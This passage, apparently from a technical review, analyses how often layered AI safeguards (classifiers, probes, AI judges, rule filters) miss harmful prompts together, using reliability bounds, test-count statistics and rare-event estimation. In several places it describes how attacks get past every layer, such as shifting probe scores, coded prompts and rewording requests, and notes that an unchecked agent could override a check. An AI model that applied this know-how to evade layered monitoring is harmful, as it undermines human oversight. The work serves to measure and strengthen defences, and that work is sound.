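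Some of the 51 errors are also debatable. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the human annotators chose the answer that Kohli counted as correct. Thirty-six of the 51 were in the third of the set on which people disagreed most.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. Kohli's panel was right by majority vote on 72.0% of items, about as often as its best judge (71.8%). *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 judge configurations that checked product information for online shops. Together they were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel did better than any single judge.

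Majority-vote accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a safeguard stack works, because a stack needs only one layer to block a request. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 failed together on 1.6%. Models that add little to a vote could still be useful as layers, though they would also cause more false refusals.

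### From wrong answers to missed attacks

Chen and Kohli both measured wrong answers to ordinary questions. Neither tested safeguards against attacks or used questions chosen to defeat the models, so their failure rates and correlations are not estimates for a safeguard stack. But the three-layer example and the common-shock formula apply to any yes-or-no results, including whether a safeguard misses an attack. Developers therefore need to count the prompts that get past every layer instead of inferring the number from pairs.

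Developers also need to check those prompts individually. If 0.5% of the prompts in a supposedly harmful test set are harmless, good safeguards should let all of them through. The measured joint miss rate would then stay at or above 0.5% however many good layers the developers added, and the mislabelled prompts would look like a weakness shared by the whole stack.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a way to screen for such mistakes. It counts a problem as evidence of a limit on the models' abilities only if the problem passes three tests. The model's answer must still differ from the reference answer after allowing for differences in order, sign or units. Researchers must be able to derive the reference answer independently, or several leading models must arrive at it. The disagreement must not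 come from an ambiguous question or from different published readings of the same chart. A comparable review for safeguards would check that the prompt was harmful under the stated policy, that every layer received it intact, and that the final response gave real help.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave two models pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same statement with "larger". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check found 30% to 78% of the false statements that both models had accepted in their written answers, and 5% to 77% of those that both models' activation probes had accepted. Developers could ask two judges whether a prompt is harmful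 and, separately, whether it is harmless. The check would miss any harmful prompt that both judges consistently called harmless, because their answers would contain no contradiction.

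## What can be guaranteed about joint failure without assuming independence?

Developers can put firm limits on a stack's joint miss rate without knowing how its layers depend on one another. If they know only each layer's miss rate, they can guarantee only that the stack misses no more often than its strongest layer. They can get a stronger guarantee by testing layers together, by limiting how often a shared cause occurs, or by adding a safeguard so simple that it may have no flaws.

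### Limits from separate miss rates

Every prompt that gets past the whole stack also gets past each layer, so the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest single miss rate. There is also a lower limit. Layer i catches a share 1 − pᵢ of the prompts, so n layers together catch at most the sum of these shares, even if no two layers catch the same prompt. All the remaining prompts get through. This gives:

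max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. Three layers that each miss 10% of prompts have a joint miss rate between zero and 10%. If the layers failed independently, the rate would be 0.1%, a hundredth of the guaranteed upper limit. Adding a fourth layer that also misses 10% would cut the independent estimate to 0.01% but leave the upper limit at 10%. The lower limit is above zero only for weak layers. For example, if one layer misses 75% of a set of prompts and another misses 73%, both must miss at least 48% of the set together.

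*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), which proposes a control system for high-risk AI, gives the same upper limit on joint failure for a set of detectors. It allows their miss rates to be multiplied only if the misses are independent.

### Limits from layers tested together

A prompt that defeats the whole stack also defeats every pair of layers in it, so the joint miss rate of any pair is an upper limit on the miss rate of every stack that contains the pair. In Yang's study of a rule filter and four AI judges, the best single layer missed 55 of the 560 dangerous actions when referrals to a human counted as misses, so no more than 55 could have got past all five layers. Only 7 got past both the filter and the Opus judge, which lowers the limit to 7, and 2 actually got past all five.

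Results for pairs can also show that joint failures must have happened. When referrals counted as catches, Opus missed 59 actions. Haiku missed 29 of those and Sonnet missed 49. Since 29 and 49 add up to 78, 19 more than 59, there must be at least 19 actions that all three judges missed. There can be at most 29, the number that Haiku and Opus both missed. If the three judges were independent, there would be about one.

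Zhenpeng Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves the tightest possible limits for three layers. If qᵢⱼ is the joint miss rate of layers i and j, the joint miss rate of all three is

at least max(0, q₁₂ + q₁₃ − p₁, q₁₂ + q₂₃ − p₂, q₁₃ + q₂₃ − p₃)

and at most min(q₁₂, q₁₃, q₂₃, 1 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ + q₁₂ + q₁₃ + q₂₃)

The last term is easy to overlook, but it can lower the limit. Suppose three weak layers each miss half of all prompts, and each pair of layers jointly misses 20%. If all three miss a share t, the share that gets past at least one layer is 150% − 60% + t, or 90% + t. This cannot exceed 100%, so t is at most 10%, whereas the pairs alone would allow 20%.

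For larger stacks, analysts can find the limits with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under given constraints:

1. List every pattern of catches and misses. Five layers have 2⁵ = 32 patterns. The share of prompts with each pattern is unknown.
2. Require the shares to be zero or more and to add up to 1.
3. For each measured rate, require the matching patterns to add up to it. If layers 1 and 4 both miss 2% of prompts, all the patterns in which both miss must total 2%.
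4. Find the largest and smallest possible share for the pattern in which every layer misses.

The program can use any measured combination, including groups of three or four layers. This is useful when some layers have never been tested together, such as when two suppliers have each tested their own classifier with the developer's model but not with the other supplier's classifier. All the measurements must describe the same population of prompts. If they come from samples, analysts should replace each exact rate with a confidence interval. Ten intervals with 99.5% confidence each will all be correct with at least 95% confidence. The number of patterns doubles with each layer and passes a million at 20. Developers who can run every layer on the same prompts don't need the method, because they can count the joint misses directly.

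### How many tests does a low rate require?

A count of zero joint misses does not prove that the rate is zero. The Clopper–Pearson method, named after two statisticians, finds the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results. If testers see x joint misses in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which they would see x or fewer only 5% of the time. If x is zero, the limit u satisfies

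(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so u is about 3/n.

| Independent trials without a joint miss | 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010%, or 1 in 100,000 |

One joint miss would raise the number of trials needed to support a joint miss rate below 1 in 100,000 from about 300,000 to about 474,000. Some programs instead report a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end is about 3.7/n when there are no misses in n trials.

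Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack stopped all 300 attacks on Llama-2, which at best supports a claim that fewer than 1% of attacks would succeed. The 300 attacks were three attempts at each of 100 harmful behaviours. If attempts at the same behaviour always had the same result, there would be only 100 independent trials, and the limit would rise to 3%. A developer who tests 300,000 rewordings of a few hundred prompts has the same problem.

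Better statistical methods cannot avoid most of this testing. Li proves a similar limit for showing that two components sometimes fail together. If they do so on 0.1% of inputs, testers need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a joint failure at least once. Any other method with the same chance of success and at most a 5% risk of a false alarm needs at least 2,300 trials.

The chance that at least one of k prompts succeeds is at most k times the joint miss rate for a single prompt, whether or not the attempts are independent. If that rate is below 1 in 100,000, the chance of any success over 500 prompts of the tested kind is at most 0.5%. If the rate is only known to be below 1%, the limit reaches 100% at 100 prompts, so it guarantees nothing for that many prompts or more.

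### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers who cannot run hundreds of thousands of tests often rely on the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from shared causes. For two components that each fail with a small probability p,

joint failure probability ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each of two safeguards fails 1% of the time and β is 10%, both fail together about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Almost all of the joint failures come from the shared cause.

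Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated β from about 12,000 maintenance records at six oil and gas installations. They looked for similar components that had failed within a set period from the same cause, such as a technician miscalibrating every sensor on a tank. Their values were two to four times those in a 2013 industry handbook, which suggests that earlier safety calculations were too optimistic.

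| Source | Equipment | β |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist in the IEC 61508 standard | Logic units that decide whether to shut a process down | 0.5–5% |
| Checklist in the IEC 61508 standard | Sensors, valves and other end devices | 1–10% |
| 2013 industry handbook | Valves, detectors and sensors | 5–7% |
| Hauge and colleagues | Pressure safety valves | 11% |
| Hauge and colleagues | Shutdown and blowdown valves | 12% |
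| Hauge and colleagues | Gas detectors, fire detectors and process sensors | 15% |
| Hauge and colleagues | Fire dampers | 20% |

These values depend on how analysts count shared failures. Of 54 dangerous failures among level sensors, 13 came from three shared events, which affected nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. Counting each event as two failures gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. The higher figure may exaggerate the risk because the nine sensors did not necessarily protect the same equipment, while the lower figure leaves out seven of the nine failures in the largest event.

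Nuclear engineers have collected such data for longer. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, used US reactor data from 1997 to 2015 and found that about 2% of failure events in groups of two components disabled both, compared with earlier estimates of 1.7% to 4.7%. Each joint failure includes two component failures, so the β corresponding to the 2% figure is about 4%.

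An average for all equipment can be misleading. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that starting estimates for strainers, which filter debris out of water, are two to three times the general estimates, while those for pumps are 40–70% lower. Shared failures in the US database fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which is good for safety but makes β harder to estimate.

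No comparable record exists for AI safeguards, and industrial values are a poor substitute. If a shared cause produced all the excess overlap in Yang's study, β would be about 46% for Haiku and Opus, more than twice the highest value in the table, and zero for the filter and Opus.

### Extra layers cannot remove a shared cause

Eslamimehr turns the common-shock model into an upper limit. Suppose a shared cause affects at most a share γ of harmful inputs. On all other inputs, the layers miss independently, at rates of no more than ε₁, …, εₙ. Then:

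joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × … × εₙ

The developer cannot use this formula to certify a joint miss rate below γ, however many layers they add. If the target is 0.1% and γ is 0.2%, improving the separate layers will not be enough. If γ is 0.05%, three layers that each miss 7.9% of the other inputs would meet the target. Eslamimehr therefore recommends reducing γ by using different suppliers, training data and types of input, and making sure the layers don't all depend on the same policy.

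The true joint miss rate could be below γ, since some layers may still work when the shared cause is present. It could also exceed the limit if the layers' other misses are correlated, for example because some inputs are harder than others.

The formula also does little to reduce testing. If the only evidence about γ is that no input has defeated every layer, developers need about 300,000 trials to show that γ is below 1 in 100,000, the same number they would need for the joint miss rate itself. They need fewer trials only if they have other evidence about γ, such as an analysis of what the layers share. Eslamimehr's experiments tested how ten AI models responded to prompts and did not measure γ for a stack.

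### Pairing a complex safeguard with one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid even if failures are not independent. The idea grew out of Littlewood's work in the early 1990s on Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so a claim that it has no faults would be implausible. The backup uses simple fixed wiring, so its design might have no faults.

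Let p_A be the probability that the complex system, A, fails when the reactor needs to shut down. Let p_B be the probability that the simple system, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. Both systems can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
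3. B's perfection is a fixed property of its design, so A's failure in a particular situation does not change the probability that B is imperfect.

Therefore:

probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

Step 3 would be wrong if p_B were an ordinary failure rate, because A's failure would suggest that the situation was difficult and that B was therefore more likely to fail too. But step 2 already assumes that B fails in every such situation if it has any flaw, so difficulty cannot make the result worse.

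In practice, nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and evidence about one can affect beliefs about the other. If A fails a test, an assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood what both systems had to do. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, take up the same problem for a backup that is only "quasi-perfect". Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by setting aside a probability C that a common fault defeats both systems:

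probability that both fail ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates if there is no such fault. They consider values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B plausible for a well-built system, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. Reducing both P_A and P_B to 1 in 10,000 would cut their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends the same limit, 1 in 100,000, on claims about common-cause faults.

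Littlewood and Povyakalo found another way to handle dependent beliefs: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is too, can be at least 85% confident that the joint failure probability is below 1 in 100 million.

### Could an AI safeguard be perfect?

A classifier, probe or AI judge could not credibly be called perfect, since a single known miss would disprove it. Simple safeguards are not necessarily perfect either. Yang's rule filter is much simpler than a language model, but it missed 13.4% of dangerous actions.

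Ordinary programs that restrict what an AI system can do are better candidates for perfection. Suppose an AI agent issues refunds, and a short program outside the model rejects any refund above $500. Engineers could prove mathematically that the program never approves a larger one. But if the aim is to prevent the theft of large sums, the program is still imperfect, because an attacker could request a hundred refunds of $499. Whether a safeguard is perfect depends on the harm it has to prevent, so proving that its code matches the written specification is not enough.

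Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend treating AI components as untrusted and checking them from outside. Conventional software can do the checking for some tasks. For general-purpose language models, they expect the checks will probably need more AI, and note that correct behaviour is hard to specify. The product limit is therefore more promising for restrictions on an agent's actions than for deciding whether an answer is harmful.

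A simple safeguard must also be able to act on its own. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored the device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Likewise, even a perfect check on an AI agent would be useless if the agent could override it.

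### When does positive dependence help?

Positive dependence can help or hurt, depending on how a system fails. A stack fails only if every layer fails, whereas a pipeline fails if any stage does. Li studied a pipeline of AI agents that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack, where an error at either stage makes the final result wrong.

Li's dependence-duality theorem covers both cases. If the failures are positively dependent in a strong sense called association, then

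probability that any component fails ≤ 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)

probability that all components fail ≥ p₁ × … × pₙ

The right-hand sides are the values for independent components. Suppose two components each fail 5% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.298, the average in Li's experiments. The chance that at least one fails is 8.3%, instead of 9.75% under independence. The chance that both fail is 1.67% instead of 0.25%, or 6.7 times as high. The same dependence would make a pipeline somewhat more reliable and a stack much less reliable, though it would also lower the stack's total rate of false refusals.

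If safeguards' misses are associated, their joint miss rate is at least the product of their individual miss rates. Misses are associated when any two quantities that never fall as more safeguards miss are never negatively correlated. This holds if every safeguard becomes more likely to miss as inputs get harder, on a single scale of difficulty, and the misses are independent of each other at any given difficulty.

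Positive correlations between all the pairs are not enough. In Li's counterexample, three components each fail half the time, and each pair fails together 27% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected from independence. These figures fit both of the following systems:

| System | At least one fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| First system | 73% | 4% |
| Second system | 96% | 27% |
| Independent components, for comparison | 87.5% | 12.5% |

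The first system, used as a stack, would fail less often than one with independent layers, even though every pair of its layers is positively correlated. The second, used as a pipeline, would fail more often than one with independent stages.

### What remains when an attacker chooses the inputs?

Guarantees based on data can fail completely when the inputs change, even without an attacker. Li calibrated models to return sets of possible answers that would omit the correct one no more than a chosen share of the time. On traffic from a different dataset, the sets omitted the correct answer every time in all 12 tests, even when the model's top answer was right up to 78% of the time.

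| Limit | What it assumes about the inputs | What remains against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet bounds and linear programming | All the measured rates describe the same population of inputs | The formulas still hold, but the miss rates on the attacker's inputs could be as high as 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | Each trial is an independent draw from the inputs that the claim covers | No guarantee for inputs chosen in a new way |
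| Beta factor and Eslamimehr's limit | Shared causes occur at a known rate | An attacker who can trigger a shared cause could raise its rate to 100% |
| Littlewood and Rushby's product | The complex layer's failure rate reflects real use, and the simple layer's perfection covers every possible input | The probability that the simple layer is imperfect, plus any allowance for common faults |

The Fréchet bounds apply only to the inputs on which the individual miss rates were measured, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's results include a small example of this problem. When they attacked their two probes separately, the attacks got past the better one 73% of the time, so the joint miss rate on those inputs could not exceed 73%. An attack on both probes together succeeded 75% of the time. The gap could be due to chance, but the bound did not apply to the second attack because it used different inputs.

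Developers can make the Clopper–Pearson limit more useful by treating a whole attack as one trial. If 300 independently chosen attackers with the same resources all fail, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attackers would succeed. This bound would not apply to attackers with more time or a new method, such as the second attack that made Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model much less effective.

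Littlewood and Rushby's product is still useful even if the attacker can always defeat the complex layer. If there is no common fault and a 1% chance that the refund check is imperfect, there is at least a 99% chance that no input will get past it. The 1% is the chance that the check has a flaw, not the share of attacks that would succeed, because an attacker who finds a flaw could use it every time.

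## How can joint failure be estimated when it is too rare to observe?

Developers need about 300,000 independent tests to show by direct counting that a stack's joint miss rate is below 1 in 100,000. They need far fewer if they concentrate on inputs that are likely to fail, or if they extrapolate from more common failures. Both approaches rely on assumptions in place of the missing tests, and researchers have tried few of these methods on real safeguard stacks.

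### Testing one layer on another's misses

The simplest design is to collect harmful prompts that one layer misses and send only those to the next layer. The joint miss rate is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the next layer's miss rate on those prompts.

Suppose an input classifier misses 1% of harmful prompts and an output classifier misses 30% of those, so the joint miss rate is 0.3%. Testers who send 10,000 random harmful prompts to both classifiers will see about 30 joint misses, and their 95% interval for the joint miss rate will run from about 0.20% to 0.43%. If they instead test the output classifier on 1,000 prompts that the input classifier is known to miss, they will see about 300 joint misses and can estimate the 30% conditional miss rate to within about three percentage points.

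Testers still have to measure the input classifier's 1% miss rate on random prompts. With 10,000 prompts, it would miss about 100, so the estimated rate could be off by about a fifth in either direction. That is now the main source of error, so testing more random prompts would help more than testing additional known misses. These extra tests take fairly little compute because only the input classifier has to run.

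The known misses must resemble those that occur in use. Suppose half of the input classifier's misses in use are prompts in rare languages and half are requests framed as fiction. The output classifier misses 50% of the rare-language prompts and 10% of the fiction-framed requests, or 30% overall. If 90% of the testers' collection is framed as fiction, they will measure a 14% miss rate for the output classifier and estimate a joint miss rate of 0.14%, less than half the true rate. Collecting more prompts in the same way would make them more confident in the estimate without correcting the bias. They can correct it by weighting the results, but only if they know how common each type is among the input classifier's misses in use.

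Automated attacks are a convenient source of known misses, but they have their own bias. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a prompt tuned to get past one layer may not get past another, so these prompts could make two layers look more independent than they are against an attacker who targets both.

### Extrapolating from looser thresholds

If the layers report suspicion scores, testers can loosen the thresholds until joint misses become common and then work back to the thresholds in use:

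1. Record both layers' scores for the same harmful prompts and convert them to ranks.
2. Choose looser thresholds, such as those at which each layer misses 10% and then 1% of the prompts, and count the joint misses.
3. Estimate χ, the limit of the conditional miss rate, or η, which describes how quickly the joint miss rate falls.
4. Extend the trend to the deployed miss rate, using χ if it is positive and η if χ is zero.

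The table shows η-method forecasts for three earlier examples, with each deployed layer missing 0.1% of harmful prompts. The forecasts assume that lowering each layer's miss rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the joint miss rate by the same factor as lowering it from 10% to 1% did.

| Dependence between the layers | Joint miss rate when each misses 10% | Each misses 1% | Forecast for 0.1% | True rate at 0.1% |
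|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.13% | 0.005% | 0.0054% |
| Student t copula, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | 3.8% | 0.29% | 0.022% | 0.026% |
| Independent, except for 0.05% of prompts in a code that neither layer can read | 1.04% | 0.059% | 0.0033% | 0.050% |

The forecast is good for both copulas but too low by a factor of 15 for the coded prompts, because they have little effect at the looser thresholds. Chance adds further error. With 10,000 prompts and a Gaussian copula, only about 13 would get past both layers at the 1% setting, so the forecast could easily be half or twice the right value.

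Looser thresholds give testers more joint misses to count, but those misses are less like the rare ones that matter. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that methods of this kind use only a small part of the sample. At the 1% setting, for example, they use the 100 lowest of each layer's 10,000 scores.

In *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005) choose a threshold by looking for a plateau, a run of neighbouring thresholds over which the coefficient barely changes. They calculate the coefficient at every threshold and smooth the results with moving averages that each cover about 1% of the data. Starting from the most extreme threshold, they take the first plateau and average its values. With 1,000 observations, a plateau covers 31 thresholds. If they find none, they set the coefficient to zero.

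A stable estimate can still be wrong. Frahm and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a mixture of two normal distributions, which has no tail dependence. At every threshold, the estimated tail dependence was nearly the same as for data from a Gumbel copula with a true coefficient of 0.64. A test set that combines two types of attack could mislead developers in the same way.

Frahm and colleagues compared estimators on simulated samples of 5,000 observations. When the data came from a t distribution with a true coefficient of 0.44, three estimators that don't require a specific copula averaged 0.42 to 0.45. When the true coefficient was zero, the same estimators averaged 0.24 to 0.36. The estimator that varied least was the furthest from zero, and its error was 34 times its standard deviation. They therefore recommend testing whether tail dependence exists before estimating its strength. They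 also show that fitting the wrong distribution to each variable can almost hide tail dependence. Testers avoid this mistake by using ranks.

For safeguards, mistaking fading dependence for tail dependence would make the estimate too cautious. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* describes a more dangerous mistake, which is to smooth the measured copula. A smooth copula cannot have tail dependence, so the estimated coefficient will always be zero.

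An attacker can also invalidate the trend by changing the scores. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack got past their mid-layer probe by moving the scores of harmful prompts into the range of harmless ones.

### Forecasting from prompts that failed

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extrapolation to predict how a model will respond to far more prompts than testers can try. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that usually fails may occasionally work. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful output its elicitation probability. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among n prompts in four steps:

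1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small values, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line.
4. Fit a line and extend it to a share of 1/n.

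Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts works 0.1% of the time and the most effective of 1,000 works 1% of the time. The natural logarithm of the success rate p has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6.9 to −4.6. If each further tenfold increase in prompts moves it a third of the remaining distance, the most effective of 10,000 prompts will work 4.6% of the time and the most effective of 100,000 will work 13%.

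Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. The researchers calculated the probability that each prompt would produce one specific harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared that forecast with the actual highest.

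The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share rose to 86%. Some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores was less accurate, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method that used only the ten highest scores.

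Measuring the probability of one specific answer misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

In these tests, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source, and no attacker adapted to the model. With only ten scores, a few unusual prompts can also change the forecast considerably.

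Developers would have to modify the method to use it on a stack. A typical classifier always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so any prompt it blocks has an elicitation probability of zero, however close it came to getting through. Developers could instead put the layers' scores on one scale and record, for each prompt, the largest amount by which any layer's score exceeds its blocking threshold. A prompt gets past every layer if this margin is below zero, so forecasting the lowest margin among n prompts would also forecast joint failure.

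*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models to make this kind of forecast more accurate. It divides the training tasks into a small set for fitting the line and a large set that represents deployment, then adjusts the model to bring the large set's scores closer to the line. It uses a task's score only when the adjustment would also lower the risk on that task. This should keep the model from becoming more predictable by failing more often.

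### Importance sampling

Testers can also choose inputs that are likely to fail and then correct for having chosen them. This is importance sampling. The estimate is the average over the tested inputs of

(p(x) / q(x)) × h(x)

where p(x) is the probability of input x in the population of interest, q(x) is the probability that the testers pick it, and h(x) is 1 if it gets past every layer and 0 otherwise.

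Suppose 0.1% of harmful prompts use a rare code, 20% of those get past every safeguard, and no other prompts do. The joint miss rate is then 0.02%, so a test of 1,000 random harmful prompts would probably find no joint misses. If testers instead use the code in half of the 1,000 prompts, they will see about 100 joint misses. Coded prompts are 0.1% of harmful prompts but 50% of the test, so each miss is weighted by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02%, which is correct. But if another group of prompts also gets past every safeguard and the testers almost never pick from it, their estimate will usually be too low.

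*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often random text would make a model predict one particular token, a word or part of a word, next. The models had one to four layers of computation. The researchers used about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, but each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

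Importance sampling gave Wu and Hilton their best results. The best alternative, recombination, split the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combined parts from different inputs, turning 1,000 samples into a million artificial ones. This treats uncorrelated parts as independent, a kind of mistake that can also mislead developers about safeguards. In later tests, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that recombination overestimated the rarest probabilities, while importance sampling often estimated them as zero because it found no examples. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros using the true probabilities, which a developer would not know.

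In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful requests. They altered each model's internal state to make it refuse less often, then sampled its answers. They gave less weight to harmful answers that the original model was less likely to produce. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and they matched ordinary sampling's results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

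Many requests had a small chance of success. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Rewording one request to another model, Phi-4, without changing its meaning raised the estimated probability of compliance from about one in a million to 19%.

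This method may be the easiest to extend to a stack, since developers could count an answer as a failure only if it also got past their output classifier. It requires access to the model's weights, which developers have. Angell and colleagues also report probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion, but they could not check these against their 10,000 ordinary samples.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. To apply it to a stack, testers could start with 1,000 random harmful prompts and keep the 100 that came closest to getting past every layer. They would copy these and make small random changes until they had 1,000 again, rejecting any change that made a prompt easier to catch than any of the 100 they kept. They would also have to accept or reject changes so that prompts keep their original relative frequencies. If they repeated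 this until prompts got past every layer, and it took five stages that each kept a tenth of the prompts, the estimated joint miss rate would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Small changes are hard to define for text, so Parulekar and Liu apply them to the model's internal state instead. They tested splitting on Wu and Hilton's small models. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat every other method on two of the three models and tied with recombination on the third. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. Some internal states found by splitting may not correspond to any real text, and Parulekar and Liu warn that their estimates are not safety guarantees.

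Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated attack works similarly. It carries over the best quarter of its 24 candidate prompts in each of 30 generations. But it doesn't account for how common each prompt would be in ordinary use, so it can find joint failures but can't estimate how often they occur.

### Models for small samples

When joint misses are few, analysts can use a model to draw on information from all the layers' other results. A latent class model assumes that prompts belong to hidden classes and that the layers fail independently within each class:

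joint miss rate = Σ w_c × m_c1 × … × m_ck

where w_c is the share of prompts in class c and m_ci is layer i's miss rate on that class. A model with two classes needs results from at least three layers. Two layers provide only three independent figures for five unknowns, while three layers provide seven figures for seven unknowns.

A factor model replaces the classes with a continuous scale, such as input difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted such a model to their stack, but used it to explain the overlap between safeguards, not to predict rare joint misses.

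*CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) compared several estimators on a different task, choosing language models so that at least one would answer a question correctly. It used each estimator to order the models, then measured how many calls it took to keep the share of questions that every called model got wrong below 5% or 10%. The tests covered ten datasets and groups of 11 to 500 models. The baseline simply counted errors. At each step, it added the model that correctly answered the most questions that all the earlier models had got wrong.

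| Estimator | Extra calls compared with counting, all groups | Extra calls, groups of 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Latent classes | +0.42 | −0.65 |
| Share of questions that both models in a pair miss | +1.59 | +0.13 |
| Student t copula | +1.77 | −0.68 |
| Gaussian copula | +1.97 | −0.09 |
| Rank correlation | +2.04 | +0.26 |
| Correlation between errors | +6.25 | +0.98 |
| Random order | +7.78 | +4.19 |

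Counting did best overall, followed by the latent class model. In groups of 100, the t copula and latent classes did slightly better than counting. Across all groups, ordinary correlation between errors did little better than a random order. These results are evidence about which models complement one another, but the test did not measure how accurately each estimator predicts a joint failure rate. The target rates were also far higher than those developers want for safeguards, and the test included no attacker.

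Kasa and colleagues also tried shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate towards a default value. They divided the measured rate at which all the models failed together by the rate expected if their failures were independent. When there were few questions that every model failed, they moved this ratio towards 1. Using the ratio to decide when to stop calling models changed nothing in 12 of 20 comparisons and gave no overall improvement.

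Shrinking an estimate of dependence towards independence could be dangerous because it can understate how often safeguards fail together. Suppose a test finds joint misses 20 times as common as independence predicts, but the analyst gives this measurement a weight of 40% because it rests on two prompts, and gives independence the other 60%. The ratio falls to 8.6, which cuts the estimated joint miss rate by more than half. Shrinking towards the dependence measured between similar safeguards would be more cautious.

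Developers who want a guarantee need data, however good their estimator is. Kasa and colleagues prove that their type of calibration cannot certify an average failure rate below 1/(n + 1) from n test questions. A target of 1 in 100,000 would require at least 99,999 questions.

### Label errors and adaptive attackers

Harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful put a lower limit on the measured joint miss rate, because safeguards that correctly let them through are counted as missing them. If 10 of 10,000 test prompts are mislabelled this way, that limit is 0.1%, which is 100 times too high if the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

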